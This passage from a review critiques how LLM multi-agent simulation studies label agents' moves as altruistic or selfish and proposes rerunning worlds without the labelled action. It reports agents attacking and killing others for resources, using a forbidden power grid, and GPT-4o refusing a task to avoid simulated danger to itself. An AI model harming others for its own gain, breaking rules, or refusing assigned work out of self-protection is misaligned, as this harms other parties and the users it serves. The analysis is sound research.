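Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, came closest to Hamilton's table. They put 225 agents in a city of nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. An agent's reward depends on $\rho$, the share of places in its neighbourhood that are taken:

$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

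The reward is highest, at 1, when a neighbourhood is half full, so the best total is 225, with 25 agents in every neighbourhood. The agents' prompt included this formula and defined the collective reward as the sum of everyone's rewards, but it didn't list the payoffs of each move.

Li and colleagues labelled each move by how it changed the mover's reward and the total reward. They called a move "altruistic sacrifice" if the mover lost and the total rose, and "selfish gain" if the mover gained and the total fell. These two labels always agree with Hamilton's altruism and selfishness, but their other labels may not, because the total includes the mover's own reward. Suppose an agent leaves a neighbourhood of 5 for one of 25. Its reward rises from 0.20 to 0.98, while everyone else's combined reward falls by 0.66. Li and colleagues would label this move "win-win" because the total rises by 0.12,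 but it is selfish in Hamilton's table because the mover gains and the others lose. This mismatch requires a nearly empty neighbourhood, so it may be rare.

The models differed greatly. The figures below come from runs in which the agents couldn't communicate. "Altruistic" moves raised the total without benefiting the mover, and "egoistic" moves lowered the total without costing the mover anything:

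| Model | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues called the first three models "Altruistic Optimizers" and the last three "Adaptive Egoists", because they expected egoists to become more altruistic under social influence. A public message board raised Qwen's share of altruistic moves to 22.7% and o1-mini's to 2.7%, but o3-mini's stayed at zero. The name "egoist" also doesn't suit Qwen, which made no egoistic moves without the board. A third of its moves lowered both its own reward and the total, which looks more like poor planning than egoism. The study gives no margins of error, and Gemini's percentages are consistent with as few as 13 moves.

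An action's label can change within one step. In one logged case, a DeepSeek-R1 agent moved to a less crowded neighbourhood, which lowered its reward from 0.98 to 0.96 and raised the total by 1.40. Judged on that step alone, the move was altruistic. One step later, after others had moved too, every neighbourhood had 25 agents and everyone's reward was 1. If the agent had stayed and the others had made the same moves, it would have been one of 26 and its reward would still have been 0.98. By that comparison, moving raised its own reward by 0.02, so the move was mutually beneficial. But if it had stayed, another agent might have moved instead, so only a rerun could measure the difference it made.

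An agent's stated reason can also rest on bad arithmetic. An o1-mini agent moved for its "personal satisfaction", expecting its reward to rise from 0.84 to 0.86 while the total stayed the same. Under the study's formula, these can't both be true. The total would stay the same if the agent moved from a neighbourhood of 33 to one of 32, because the two would swap sizes. But the agent would then be one of 33 again, with a reward of 0.84, so a move made for a selfish reason gained it nothing.

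### Rerunning the world without the action

The studies used the following labels, and none of them repeated a run with the labelled action removed:

| Study | What received a label | Basis of the label | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Sharing and attacks | Name of the action, with stated reasons as examples | Probably six per model and prompt |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Transfers and use of the grid | Name of the action | Ten per model and setting |
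| Zhou and colleagues | Each agent's moral type | Prompt, checked by a judge | 20 in total |
| Li and colleagues | Each move | Immediate change in own and total reward | One set of figures per condition |

These worlds suit the replay procedure described earlier because researchers can save everything in them except the workings of the language models. In the Sugarscape-style world, an agent's reply has separate lines for movement, sharing, attacks and messages. A researcher could delete an attack and the message announcing it, and leave the rest of the turn unchanged. If the message stayed, the intended victim might respond to an attack that never happened. In the power simulation, each agent takes only one action per turn, so a researcher who removes a transfer must choose a replacement, such as waiting.

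Cost is not a serious obstacle, at least for small worlds. Mohammadi and Yavari spent less than $30 on 570 runs, or about five cents each. At that price, 100 pairs of complete runs would cost about $10.

### A contest for finding mutual gains

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in scenarios that the agents' developers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for text-based scenarios such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the code around it.

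In most scenarios, an agent could achieve its goal only by finding opportunities that also benefited others. The contest therefore rewarded mutual benefit and did not test for altruism, so a shrewd agent that cared only about its own profit could do very well. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for fruit that a buyer values at 5. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both better off than no sale. Selling for 1 coin would be altruism (−1/+4), but the organisers had asked for agents that cooperate while minimising "irrational losses".

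The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent supplied for comparison. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was bad at persuading others rather than unwilling to help. Several participants said their agents did much better in the practice scenarios, so some teams may have tuned their agents too closely to those.

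### Changing the prompt

Small additions to a prompt can greatly change behaviour. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. If there were six trials per prompt, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

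GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when the model was told it was in a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this is because the aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. The result doesn't establish this, because being told about the game may have led the model to imitate a different kind of story, such as one about players who follow rules of fair play.

Mohammadi and Yavari tried adding two statements about feelings. One told agents that they feel guilty after using the forbidden grid and want to make up for it. The other told them that giving or receiving power makes them feel satisfied and connected to the group. The effect on Qwen 2.5 72B depended on the setting:

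| Setting | Transfers per run, before and after | Uses of the grid per run, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest (30 units each) | 0, 19.4 | 19.7, 1.8 |
| Hardest (10 units each) | 0, 1.9 | 31.3, 20.8 |

Agents came to make transfers often when nobody needed them, but still rarely made them when a transfer could have saved a life. In the easiest setting, the average transfer was only about 2.4 units. The agents may have made transfers because the prompt associated them with a good feeling, whether or not they helped anyone. In the hardest setting, some agents planned to use the grid first and make up for it later.

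Rewording a prompt seems to matter less than changing what it tells agents to think about. In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack". When Zhou and colleagues rewrote their prompts, the judge's accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. By contrast, Li and colleagues told agents to plan for the long term and to consider how others would react to their moves. With these instructions and no message board, o1-mini's share of egoistic moves fell from 14.5% to zero, although the model made no altruistic moves either.

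### What this means for deployed agents

The attack and sharing rates in these simulations are poor predictions for agents in use because they come from particular prompts and mostly from models that developers have since replaced. As with stated points, it is also doubtful that lost energy is a real cost to a model. However, the experiments show that some models will kill another agent in a simulation for its resources, even when nobody has told them to survive.

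Another of Masumori and Ikegami's tests is closer to ordinary use because the agents had a task, which was to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. Claude Sonnet 4 always complied on both routes. If a deployed agent refused a task to avoid a risk to itself, its user might bear the loss. But the user might prefer keeping the agent to having the task done, so a refusal is not necessarily selfish.

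Action names would be just as unreliable in a deployed system. Suppose two companies' agents share a server, and one uses a command called "kill" to stop the other's program. If the program had frozen and was slowing both agents down, stopping it was an act of mutual benefit. If the program was halfway through a useful calculation, stopping it was probably selfish, or spiteful if the first agent gained nothing and wasted its own time.
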